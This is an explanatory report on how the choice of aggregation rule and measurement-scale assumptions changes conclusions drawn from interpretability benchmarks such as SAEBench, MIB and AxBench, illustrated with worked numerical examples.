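# How the way scores are combined shapes conclusions from interpretability benchmarks

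## What do interpretability benchmarks score, and where are scores combined?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations and passes them through layers with millions or billions of learned weights to predict the next piece of text. Anyone who has the weights can look up all of these numbers, but they aren't labelled. Researchers therefore look for parts of the computation that a person can name, and for how those parts connect to produce a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description.

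An interpretability benchmark tests several entrants, which may be methods or whole models, on a fixed set of tasks. A task is one dataset or one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. A metric is a rule that turns a test result into a number, and a score is the number one entrant gets on one task under one metric. With ten tasks and three metrics, each entrant gets thirty scores, which have to be combined to reach a single conclusion such as "A is more interpretable than B". An aggregation rule is a function that combines many scores, or many rankings, into one. Different aggregation rules can lead to different conclusions from the same scores.

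### Sparse autoencoders

The most obvious thing to read in a network is the single neuron, one number in one layer. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave the usual reason for looking elsewhere: each concept spreads over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in a more readable form. Its encoder takes the activations x and computes a much longer list,

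h = ReLU(Ex + b),

where E and b are learned and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of h is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Dh + c. Apart from the constant c, this is a sum of learned directions, one for each active latent, each scaled by how strongly its latent is active. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard quantity that training minimises:

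L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all latents' strengths, weighted by λ, and minimising it pushes most latents to zero. The average number of latents active at once is the SAE's L0, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. An SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 50 describes each activation with about fifty directions. Fewer active latents leave less to interpret but usually make the reconstruction worse. Designers have mostly compared SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0.

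Anthropic found a latent in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, and on pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the latent and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

Good reconstruction at a low L0 does not guarantee interpretable latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time and still give no insight. Absorption is a subtler failure. Suppose an SAE has one latent for pigs and one for mammals, so a text about a pig activates both. Training can lower L0 by turning the mammal latent into "mammals except pigs", a category nobody would have chosen. Failures like these are why benchmarks have added to the two traditional measures.

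The need for SAEs is now less certain. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description as SAE latents do, so any comparison should include plain neurons.

### Circuits

A circuit is the part of a model's computation, written as nodes and edges, that suffices for one task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied small models trained on Python code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and their circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the earliest layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head, a component that moves information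 between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next.

To test whether such a circuit suffices, the researchers froze every other node at its average activation and checked that the model still did the task. When they instead disabled only the circuit, performance fell sharply.

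Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, put a number on this kind of test. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". Let m be the gap between the model's internal scores for the two competing answers. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is then

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ stands for the network with every component disabled. If the gap is 4 in the full network, 0 in the disabled one and 3 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.75.

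The edge counts of the string-closing circuit and MIB's circuits can't be compared directly as measures of circuit size, because their nodes are different units. A node in the string-closing circuit is a single neuron or channel, while a node in MIB is typically an entire attention head or layer component.

### Two comparisons under one name

"More interpretable" can describe a method or a model. Some comparisons keep the language model fixed and compare how well different methods or SAE designs explain it. Others compare language models with different designs to see which is easier to understand. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a design intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the model's own path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. Steerling-8B, presented in *Scaling Inherently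 Interpretable Language Models* (2026), is a recent attempt at such a design.

A metric made for comparing SAEs trained on the same model may fail when used to compare SAEs from different models. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs from the random network scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, a metric of how separately an SAE stores different concepts. The metric is based on changes in the accuracy of simple classifiers, and those classifiers start from a much lower accuracy in a random network. The researchers designed their metrics for SAEs trained on the same model, and they caution against reading the result as a comparison between models.

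This report returns to four published cases, the first three of which compare methods on the same language model. SAEBench scores more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. MIB compares methods for locating circuits and single variables across four tasks and five models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of detecting a concept in a model and of steering the model's text towards it. It finds that SAEs perform much worse than simple prompting, a conclusion that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes. The fourth case, the weight-sparse transformer study, compares language models built differently, and reports circuits roughly sixteen times smaller in models whose weights are mostly zero than in ordinary dense models.

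### Three means and an average rank

If an entrant has n positive scores, where higher is better, their arithmetic mean is their sum divided by n. Their geometric mean is the nth root of their product. Their harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one score close to zero pulls it close to zero whatever the others are. Average rank depends on the order of the entrants on each task, not on the size of their scores. The best entrant on a task gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. An entrant's average rank is the mean of its ranks over all tasks, so lower is better.

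Here are two invented entrants on three tasks, with scores out of 100.

| Entrant | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 10 | **50.0** | 35.6 | 22.9 | **1.33** |
| B | 60 | 40 | 30 | 43.3 | **41.6** | **40.0** | 1.67 |

A wins by arithmetic mean and average rank, and B wins by geometric and harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean depends on differences, and A is ahead because it gains 30 and 10 points on the first two tasks and loses only 20 on the third. The geometric mean depends on ratios. A's scores are 1.5 times, 1.25 times and one third of B's, and B wins because the product of these ratios, 0.625, is below 1. The harmonic mean gives A's low third score even more weight. Average rank depends only on A's two wins and one loss. If A's third score rose from 10 to 29, A would still lose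 that task and the average ranks would not change, but A would win by all three means.

If A were at least as good as B on every task and better on one, all four rules would choose A.

### The levels at which numbers are combined

Even a single score can combine many results. For automated interpretability, Karvonen and colleagues have one language model describe a latent from texts that activate it, then test whether a language model can use the description to pick out the activating texts among fourteen new ones. They repeat this for 1,000 latents per SAE and report one number. The sample excludes latents that never activate, so having many of them does not lower an SAE's score. The choice of texts can also change the result. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports a mean of 0.52 under one such metric with one draw of examples and 0.08 with another. When several judges rate the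 same answer, their ratings must also be combined. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses the lower of two language models' ratings instead of their mean, partly because such judges can favour their own output.

Scores are also combined across a method's settings. An SAE design has no single L0, so its results form a curve, and anyone comparing designs has to choose which range of L0 to count. In SAEBench, the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts in nested groups of latents, does best on five of the eight metrics when L0 is between 40 and 200, but often has no advantage above 200. For unlearning, the removal of dangerous biological knowledge from a model, Karvonen and colleagues try sixteen settings per SAE, discard those that do too much damage to unrelated knowledge, and keep the best remaining result.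 The score therefore reflects an SAE's best case, whereas a mean would have favored SAEs that are easy to tune.

Mueller and colleagues instead measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and report areas computed from the resulting curve. This avoids picking one size, but it still assigns weights to the sizes. On their definition, circuits with more than half of the edges take up half of the range over which the area is computed, while circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges, which a person might be able to understand, take up a hundredth.

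Another part of MIB scores methods at each layer of a model, and the choice between averaging those scores and taking the best one reverses a published result. The task is to find where the model Gemma-2 2B stores its answer to easy school science questions. Distributed alignment search, which learns new directions for this task, averages 88% over all layers, compared with 82% for a method that selects among existing neurons. At each method's best layer, the neuron method leads by 99% to 94%.

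Combining scores across tasks requires deciding what counts as one task. In their main table of circuit results, Mueller and colleagues average addition and subtraction into a single arithmetic column but give easy and hard science questions a column each. A reader who averages the columns for Llama-3.1 8B therefore counts science twice and arithmetic once. Mueller and colleagues call one method the best performer "on average", though the table contains no averages. Two studies outside the four cases combine scores differently. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), a comparison of general ability, averages within each benchmark before averaging across benchmarks, so that a benchmark with many metrics doesn't count more than one with few. It reports both average accuracy and average rank. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) ranks prediction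 models on each dataset and averages the ranks, to limit the influence of noisy datasets.

Combining metrics is harder to justify, since different metrics may measure different things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four outcomes: whether an SAE recovers the structure it was meant to find, whether descriptions of its latents predict anything, whether an explanation identifies computations the model really uses, and whether the SAE helps with a practical task. Success at one does not imply success at another. Benchmarks still combine metrics. One SAEBench metric tests whether an edit can make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. Its score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how well everything else stays intact. AxBench takes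 a harmonic mean of three ratings. Karvonen and colleagues publish no overall score across SAEBench's eight metrics, but saying that one design is best on five of the eight still combines them, with equal weight for each.

The last level is the choice of language models. Wu and colleagues average over two layers in each of two models. They ran the full fine-tuning baseline only on the smaller model, so that baseline's average covers two columns of results, while the other methods' averages cover four. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The Matryoshka design was clearly better at removing misleading correlations from a classifier on Gemma, but had no such advantage on Pythia. They based their main comparisons on Gemma because it is closer to the models people use, which amounts to averaging the two models with a weight of one for Gemma and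 zero for Pythia.

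## When is a comparison of averages meaningful?

Whether an average supports a conclusion depends on what the averaged numbers represent. A day that reaches 20 °C isn't twice as hot as one that reaches 10 °C, because the ratio depends on the temperature scale. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees. Representational measurement theory is the study of which conclusions depend on such choices of scale.

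The theory grew out of a dispute over whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science studied the question for seven years in the 1930s without reaching agreement. It used a loudness scale developed by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens as its test case. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement. He distinguished them by how freely one can change the numbers without losing the information they carry.

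### How a scale gets its type

The standard example is length. *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), the field's main reference work, by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, introduces it with a set of rods. Anyone can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a longer one. A scale φ gives each rod a positive number so that

φ(a) > φ(b) exactly when a is longer than b, and

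φ(a joined to b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

The facts about the rods hold before any numbers are assigned, and the numbers only have to match them. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, name two basic problems for any such scale: showing that a matching assignment of numbers exists, and finding out how many there are. Rods can be measured in metres or feet, and any two valid assignments differ only by a positive factor. A change from one valid assignment to another is called an admissible transformation, and the class of all such transformations defines the scale's type.

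| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | Averages that give meaningful comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Median |
| Interval | x → αx + β, with α > 0 | Temperature in °C | Median, arithmetic mean |
| Ratio | x → αx, with α > 0 | Length, mass | Median and all three means |
| Absolute | None, except leaving x as it is | Number of people in a room | Any |

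Stevens did not include an absolute scale type and classified counting as a ratio scale. Luce and Suppes treat a count as absolute, because once someone has decided what to count, there is no unit left to choose.

A statement is meaningful, in this theory's sense, if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. It need not be sensible or correct. "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. For statements that involve several scales, Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, give a stricter rule that the truth of the statement must stay the same when each scale changes independently of the others. This rule often applies to benchmarks, since two tasks may be scored on unrelated scales.

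### Shared and separate changes of scale

Suppose entrants A and B have arithmetic mean scores ā and b̄ across the same tasks, with ā > b̄. Applying the same transformation x → αx + β, with α > 0, to every score changes the means to αā + β and αb̄ + β. Their difference is α(ā − b̄), which is positive, so A still has the higher mean.

Now give each task i its own αᵢ and βᵢ. The new means differ by

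(1/n) × [α₁(a₁ − b₁) + α₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + αₙ(aₙ − bₙ)].

The constants βᵢ cancel because both entrants took the same tasks. Separate zero points therefore don't affect a comparison of arithmetic means, but separate units can, because each αᵢ acts as a weight on its task. If A wins one task and B wins another, a large enough weight on B's task makes B the overall winner. In the earlier invented example, A was 20 points ahead in total despite trailing by 20 on the third task. If that task's unit becomes a third the size, its scores triple and A falls 20 points behind in total.

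For two entrants with different scores, then, the comparison of arithmetic means is meaningful under separate units only if one of them dominates the other, and in that case nobody needs the mean to see who is better. (The geometric mean does survive separate changes of unit, provided every task has a true zero.)

*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) shows that the geometric mean has its own weakness, using invented temperatures for Paris (2, 2, 4, 8 and 36 °C) and Rome (1, 2, 4, 15 and 34 °C).

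| | Paris | Rome | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, °C | 10.4 | 11.2 | Rome |
| Arithmetic mean, °F | 50.72 | 52.16 | Rome |
| Geometric mean, °C | 5.40 | 5.27 | Paris |
| Geometric mean, °F | 46.74 | 48.17 | Rome |

The arithmetic mean gives the same answer in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the geometric mean doesn't. It depends on ratios, which change with the scale. The lowest reading in Paris is double the lowest in Rome in Celsius, but only about 5% higher in Fahrenheit (35.6 versus 33.8). Any score whose zero point is set by convention has this problem.

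On an ordinal scale, even a comparison of arithmetic means isn't meaningful, because renumbering the labels in the same order can reverse it. Ferrante and colleagues number the sweetness labels on sparkling wine by the upper limit of sugar content, so that "extra brut" is 6 and "demi-sec" is 50. One winery's five bottles score 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32, and another's score 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50. The first winery has the higher mean, 14.6 against 14.2. Squaring every number keeps the labels in the same order but gives the second winery the higher mean, 534.2 against 305.8. The first winery has the higher median under both numberings.

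### The scales of common interpretability scores

The number of edges in a circuit is a count, so it is on an absolute scale. The statement "Model A's circuits have fewer edges on average than model B's" is therefore meaningful if an edge is the same kind of thing in both. If the edges are different kinds of thing, as in the string-closing circuit and MIB's circuits, each count has its own unit, and the result for separate units applies.

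Probe accuracy is the share of examples that a simple classifier gets right using a model's activations or an SAE's latents. Its unit and zero are also fixed, since 0 means every answer was wrong and 1 means every answer was right. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, point out that such fractions fit none of Stevens's types, because they are bounded at both ends and even a small shift can push them past a bound. They do fit the absolute type, where Luce and Suppes also place probability. A difference in mean accuracy is therefore meaningful as a comparison of how often the classifiers were right, with every task counting equally.

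Interchange intervention accuracy is also a proportion. Researchers use it to test whether certain activations hold a variable, such as the digit to carry in an addition. They run the model on one input, replace those activations with the ones from a second input, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. The score is the share of input pairs for which it does. The percentages in MIB for distributed alignment search and its neuron-based alternative are scores of this kind.

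Correcting accuracies for guessing rescales them differently on tasks with different chances of guessing correctly. If guessing succeeds with probability c, the usual correction turns an accuracy p into (p − c)/(1 − c). A 10-point lead then grows to 20 points on a task with two possible answers, but only to about 11 on a task with ten. These unequal changes can reverse a comparison of mean accuracies. Raw and corrected accuracy are both reasonable measures, but a conclusion about one may not hold for the other.

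Loss recovered measures how well an SAE's reconstruction can stand in for the original activations. Let H be the language model's normal loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Let H_SAE be its loss when it has to work with the reconstruction, and H₀ its loss when the researchers set those activations to zero. Then

loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than setting the activations to zero scores 0. Changing the unit of loss multiplies all three terms by the same factor, which cancels. The score still depends on the choice of H₀, because researchers could also disable activations by setting them to their average value, which usually raises the loss less. In an invented example with two kinds of text as the tasks, one SAE raises the model's loss by 0.2 on task 1 and 0.5 on task 2, and a second SAE raises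 it by 0.6 and 0.25. Setting the activations to zero raises the loss by 10 on task 1 and 5 on task 2, while setting them to their average raises it by 4 and 5.

| How H₀ is obtained | SAE | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | First | 98% | 90% | 94.0% |
| Zeros | Second | 94% | 95% | **94.5%** |
| Averages | First | 95% | 90% | **92.5%** |
| Averages | Second | 85% | 95% | 90.0% |

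Changing the baseline from zeros to averages puts the first SAE ahead of the second, although neither SAE has changed. The new baseline multiplies every shortfall from 100% on task 1 by 2.5 and leaves task 2 unchanged, so it again changes the unit on one task but not the other. Loss recovered is therefore an absolute scale for anyone with a reason to insist on one baseline, but for anyone who regards the baseline as a convention, comparing means across tasks is meaningful only under dominance. The same holds for the faithfulness score in MIB, which has the same form and uses the fully disabled network as its baseline.

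Ratings from a language model judge are ordinal. In AxBench the judge gives 0, 1 or 2, and the step from 0 to 1 isn't necessarily equal to the step from 1 to 2. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, model such ratings as ordered categories whose boundaries can be unevenly spaced. They also give each judge its own severity, since a strict judge and a lenient one can rate the same answer differently. They warn that treating ordinal ratings as interval data can invert estimated effects, and that collecting more ratings doesn't fix this.

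Suppose one method gets ratings of 1, 1 and 1, and another gets 0, 0 and 2. The first has the higher mean, 1 against 0.67, but if the top label were 4 instead of 2, the second would lead with 1.33. The share of answers at or above each label is still meaningful because it doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If one method had at least as large a share at every label, it would have at least as high a mean under any relabelling that keeps the order, because the mean is the lowest label plus the sum of those shares, each multiplied by the size of the step up to its label. Here, the first method has the larger share at the middle label or above (all of its answers, against a third), and the second has the larger share at the top label (a third, against none). Which method is better therefore depends on how much a 2 should count relative to a 1, which someone has to decide.

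### What the numbers stand for

Most of these scores are counts or proportions, which cause few problems until a researcher reads them as amounts of interpretability. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this distinction for benchmarks in general. Using a score to estimate how often a model will be wrong on new data of the same kind is a statistical task that needs little measurement theory, but measuring an underlying quality requires further assumptions that connect the score to that quality.

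Which model has the higher average can depend on the scale used. Suppose a probe reads concepts from model A with 99% accuracy on one task and 60% on another, and from model B with 90% and 70%. B has the higher mean accuracy, 80% against 79.5%. But a researcher could argue that interpretability should follow the odds of a correct reading, since moving from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the errors. On the natural scale for that argument, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), A has the higher mean, 2.50 against 1.52. Both scales put the results on each task in the same order, and nothing in the data makes either one the true scale of interpretability.

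The same reversal can happen with edge counts. Suppose one model has circuits of 10 and 400 edges on two tasks, and another has circuits of 100 and 350. The first has fewer edges on average, 205 against 225. But if understanding a circuit means checking how each edge interacts with every other, the effort depends on the number of pairs of edges, and the first model has more of these, 79,845 in total against 66,025. Which model's circuits are easier to understand therefore depends on how a reader's effort grows with the number of edges, which is an open question.

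Length has a scale because people can compare and join rods in ways that obey known laws. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names interpretability among the attributes that researchers might measure in this way, but a scale would first need an agreed procedure for deciding which of two models is more interpretable. For even an ordinal scale, the procedure would have to give a result for every pair, without ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. These conditions are not trivial to meet, since one model's outputs might be easier to predict while another's facts might be easier to edit. For an interval scale, people would also need to compare differences, such as whether A is ahead of B by more than C is ahead of D.

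Psychologists have long had the same problem with ability tests. Luce and Suppes exclude such tests from their account, arguing that counting correct answers, with no axioms behind it, is not a representational measurement of an attribute. Statistical models that infer a hidden ability from the answers don't solve the problem by themselves. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports the objection that any increasing transformation of the inferred abilities gives an equally valid model.

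### Does scale type restrict statistics?

Many statisticians reject the idea that a scale's type should decide which calculations are allowed. Their best-known argument is a parable by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor sells numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The numbers only identify players, so they are on what Stevens called a nominal scale, which allows any relabelling that keeps different players' labels different. The first-year team complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low. A statistician finds that the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the team's mean is 50.3. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred times. The professor protests that football numbers can't be added, and the statistician answers that "the numbers don't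 remember where they came from".

Edward Bennett replied the following year, in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, that shirt labels can't be high or low, and that the complaint had given the numbers a second meaning. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, made that reply precise. The statistician's conclusion is about whether someone had tampered with the machine, not about the players. They argue that the mean is on an interval scale as a measure of the machine's bias, so Lord's calculation obeys the rule it was supposed to refute.

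Velleman and Wilkinson argue that scale type depends on the question someone asks of the data. At a conference reception where guests received tickets numbered in order of arrival, the winning raffle ticket was 126. One guest checked whether it matched hers, which treats the number as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Velleman and Wilkinson also note that statistics forbidden for a given scale type have often led to useful results. Stevens himself gave means of ordinal data a "pragmatic sanction" for that reason, but noted that such means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

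These objections count against software or textbooks that choose a statistical method from a variable's label. They are much weaker against the test of meaningfulness, which lets researchers average any numbers and applies only to the conclusions they draw. The average supports the conclusion that one probe was right more often than another. A researcher who concludes that one model is more interpretable is using the same numbers to answer a different question, and by Velleman and Wilkinson's own argument, the scale type may change with the question.

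Information retrieval researchers, who evaluate search engines, have had a similar dispute. One of their metrics, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or 0 if there is none. Fuhr argued in 2017 that researchers should not average it, because an average counts the drop from first place to second as much as the drop from second place to finding no relevant result. Ferrante and colleagues went further, arguing that a metric is an interval scale only if its possible values are equally spaced. They replaced each value of several popular metrics with its rank among all possible values and repeated the comparisons of search systems on standard test collections. This changed the order of the averages and about 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly.

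Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defended averaging search metrics by analogy with salaries. A university pays its professors $700, $750, $850 or $1,000 a week, depending on their grade. Their salaries can be averaged even though their grades cannot and the steps between salaries are uneven. On this view, a search metric assigns each page of results its value to the user. If users find a relevant result in first place worth twice as much as one in second place, reciprocal rank measures that value and can be averaged. Equally spaced scores would then distort that value, because falling from 99th place to 100th would count as much as falling from first to second.

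Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) replied in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that a good reason for choosing certain numbers doesn't guarantee that conclusions drawn from them are invariant. They still required an interval scale to have equally spaced values, which they derive from an axiom called solvability, and concluded that Moffat's salaries are not an interval scale and have no admissible mean. In *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, Moffat (2023) reports giving Ferro a quiz about eight professors on these pay grades, whose salaries average $812.50. Ferro answered that an average is inappropriate once we know that no other salary levels exist. By then the disagreement had practical consequences, as the organisers of a 2023 conference had asked senior reviewers to check papers against a guideline that questioned averages of reciprocal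 rank.

Moffat has the better case on spacing. A comparison of average salaries comes out the same in dollars and in euros, and money is still a ratio scale even if one employer pays only four different amounts. Solvability ensures that there are enough objects to fill the gaps on a scale, but Luce and Suppes note that for measures like length the theory can do without it if another axiom takes a different form. Ferrante and colleagues are right, though, that a plausible story about users is no substitute for evidence about them. Moffat largely accepts this. He writes that we learn little from the mean if an observer is completely free to choose the numbers, and that researchers should decide which metric fits by studying what users find useful. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) says the two camps start from different assumptions about what makes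 a metric an interval scale.

Moffat's defence can work for interpretability scores when a particular user has a particular purpose. If an engineer uses probes to flag harmful requests, and every correct flag is worth about the same, mean accuracy over equally common kinds of request measures what the engineer cares about. A general claim that one architecture is more interpretable would need an equivalent of the salary table. Researchers might, for example, measure how long people take to predict a model's behaviour from its circuits, and show that the time saved is proportional to the drop in the number of edges.

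Where such evidence is missing, researchers can still apply other plausible transformations to the scores and see whether the conclusion changes, a check that Ferrante and colleagues quote from Robertson, another information retrieval researcher. In the example with two probing tasks, B scores higher on accuracy and A scores higher on log-odds, so those scores alone can't show which model is more interpretable.

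## What does a harmonic mean of ratings show?

AxBench uses a harmonic mean to combine ordinal ratings. Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering a model towards a concept. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents and paired each with ten ordinary user instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength of the intervention for that concept and the other five to compute the final score.

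A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges each response three times, giving 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for instruction following and for fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the three prompts, each of which tells the judge to ignore other qualities of the text. The prompt for instruction following asks only whether the response is on the instruction's topic, so a response can get a 2 without doing what the user wanted. In one case, a user needed names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, and the steered model got a 2 even though it offered names for a dinosaur channel.

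If the three ratings are c, i and f, the response scores

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any rating is 0. Wu and colleagues then take arithmetic means over responses, concepts, layers and models.

Prompting ranked first. It used an instruction that another language model wrote for each concept. LoReFT and LoRA, which train a small number of extra parameters, came next. Difference in means calculates the average difference in activations between texts with the concept and texts without it, then adds that difference to the model's activations. The SAE method adds the direction of the latent whose description names the concept.

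| Method | Mean score (0 to 2) | Share of responses with no zero rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 45% to 89% |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 37% to 74% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 31% to 62% |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 12% to 24% |
| SAE | 0.165 | 8% to 17% |

The last column follows from the scoring rule. A response with a zero rating scores 0, and any other response scores between 1 and 2. SAE-steered responses have a mean score of 0.165, so between 8.25% and 16.5% of them had no zero rating. This means at least five in six failed completely on at least one criterion.

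Prompting thus produces more responses without a zero than SAEs do, whatever numbers are assigned to the ratings. The ranges for prompting and LoReFT overlap, as do those for difference in means and SAEs, so the mean scores alone don't show which method is better in either pair. SAEs were also not competitive at detecting concepts in existing text, while difference in means was among the best methods.

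### What one zero does

Of the 27 possible sets of three ratings, 19 contain a zero and score nothing. The other eight produce only four different scores.

| Ratings, in any order | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

The harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero. The argument for this is that an answer without the concept is a failure of steering, however good it is otherwise. An unsteered model typically gives such answers, with ratings of 2, 2 and 0. An arithmetic mean would score them 1.33, higher than an answer rated 1 on every criterion. The same rule applies to the other two criteria because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat the concept and say little else.

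Unsteered models still score slightly above 0 because some answers happen to touch on the concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.15 to 0.17 for three unsteered models. The SAE score in AxBench is in the same range, although the two studies used different judges.

Like the harmonic mean, the geometric mean is zero whenever any rating is zero. On responses without a zero, the two never differ by more than 0.09. Choosing between them matters much less than deciding that one zero rating should make the combined score zero.

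Scoring a response 0 whenever any rating is 0 suits someone who wants usable text, but it can hide what a researcher wants to know about a latent. In an example from *Steering LLMs?*, amplifying a latent labelled "China" made the model answer a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The response got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0, even though it is strong evidence that the latent makes the model write about China. A concert review that kept mentioning posters got 1 on all three ratings and scored 1. *Steering LLMs?* uses only the concept rating to check whether its labels fit the latents.

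### Changing the labels

The veto depends on the number 0, which is only a label if the ratings are ordinal. Here are two responses scored under four ways of numbering the same three categories.

| Labels | Top, top and bottom rating | Three middle ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.8 | **2** |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 5 | **4.09** | 4 |

The judge's opinion is the same in every row, but the order of the responses reverses between the first row and the last. The harmonic mean therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the second response is better, because that conclusion fails the test of meaningfulness.

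A defender of the rule can reply that the zero is a true zero. The concept prompt reserves 0 for a concept that is "not present at all", so giving that category a positive number such as 3 would misrepresent it. This reply justifies letting a single zero rating make the combined score zero. If the bottom label has to be 0, a response with a zero rating scores below one with three middle ratings, whatever positive numbers the other categories get.

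A harmonic mean of ratings doesn't show how much a 2 is worth relative to a 1, but AxBench's main result barely depends on that. With the lower labels fixed at 0 and 1, the top label would have to rise from 2 to nearly 11 before SAEs could overtake prompting. Even at that value, they would do so only if every SAE response without a zero had three top ratings and every prompting response without a zero had three middle ones.

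The reply is also weaker for fluency than for the concept. Under the fluency prompt, text scores 0 if it is "highly unnatural", for instance because it is repetitive. Such text has very poor fluency, but not necessarily none.

### Agreement between the judge and people

Mistakes at the bottom of the scale can change the score a lot, because a 0 on any criterion makes the whole score 0. If the judge gives a 1 where a 2 was right, an otherwise perfect response drops from 2 to 1.5. If it gives a 0 where a 1 was right, the response drops to 0. In one example from *Steering LLMs?*, the label was ornithology and the model described Walt Disney as a plain bird that grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave the concept 0 and the other criteria 1 each. A concept rating of 1 would have raised the score from 0 to 1.

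Rating errors that cancel out in an arithmetic mean can still lower the harmonic mean. Suppose every response deserves a 1 on all three ratings, but each rating independently has a 10% chance of being scored 0 and a 10% chance of being scored 2. The average rating stays at 1, while the average harmonic mean falls to 0.78.

Yang and colleagues report how AxBench's judge compared with five people, who each rated 30 steered responses. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people. The judge's ratings predicted a person's ratings about as well as another person's did, but neither predicted them very well, since a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variance. A small trial with Danish students, in *Steering LLMs?*, suggested that people rate some responses more generously than the judge does, but found no clear sign that the judge favours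 particular methods.

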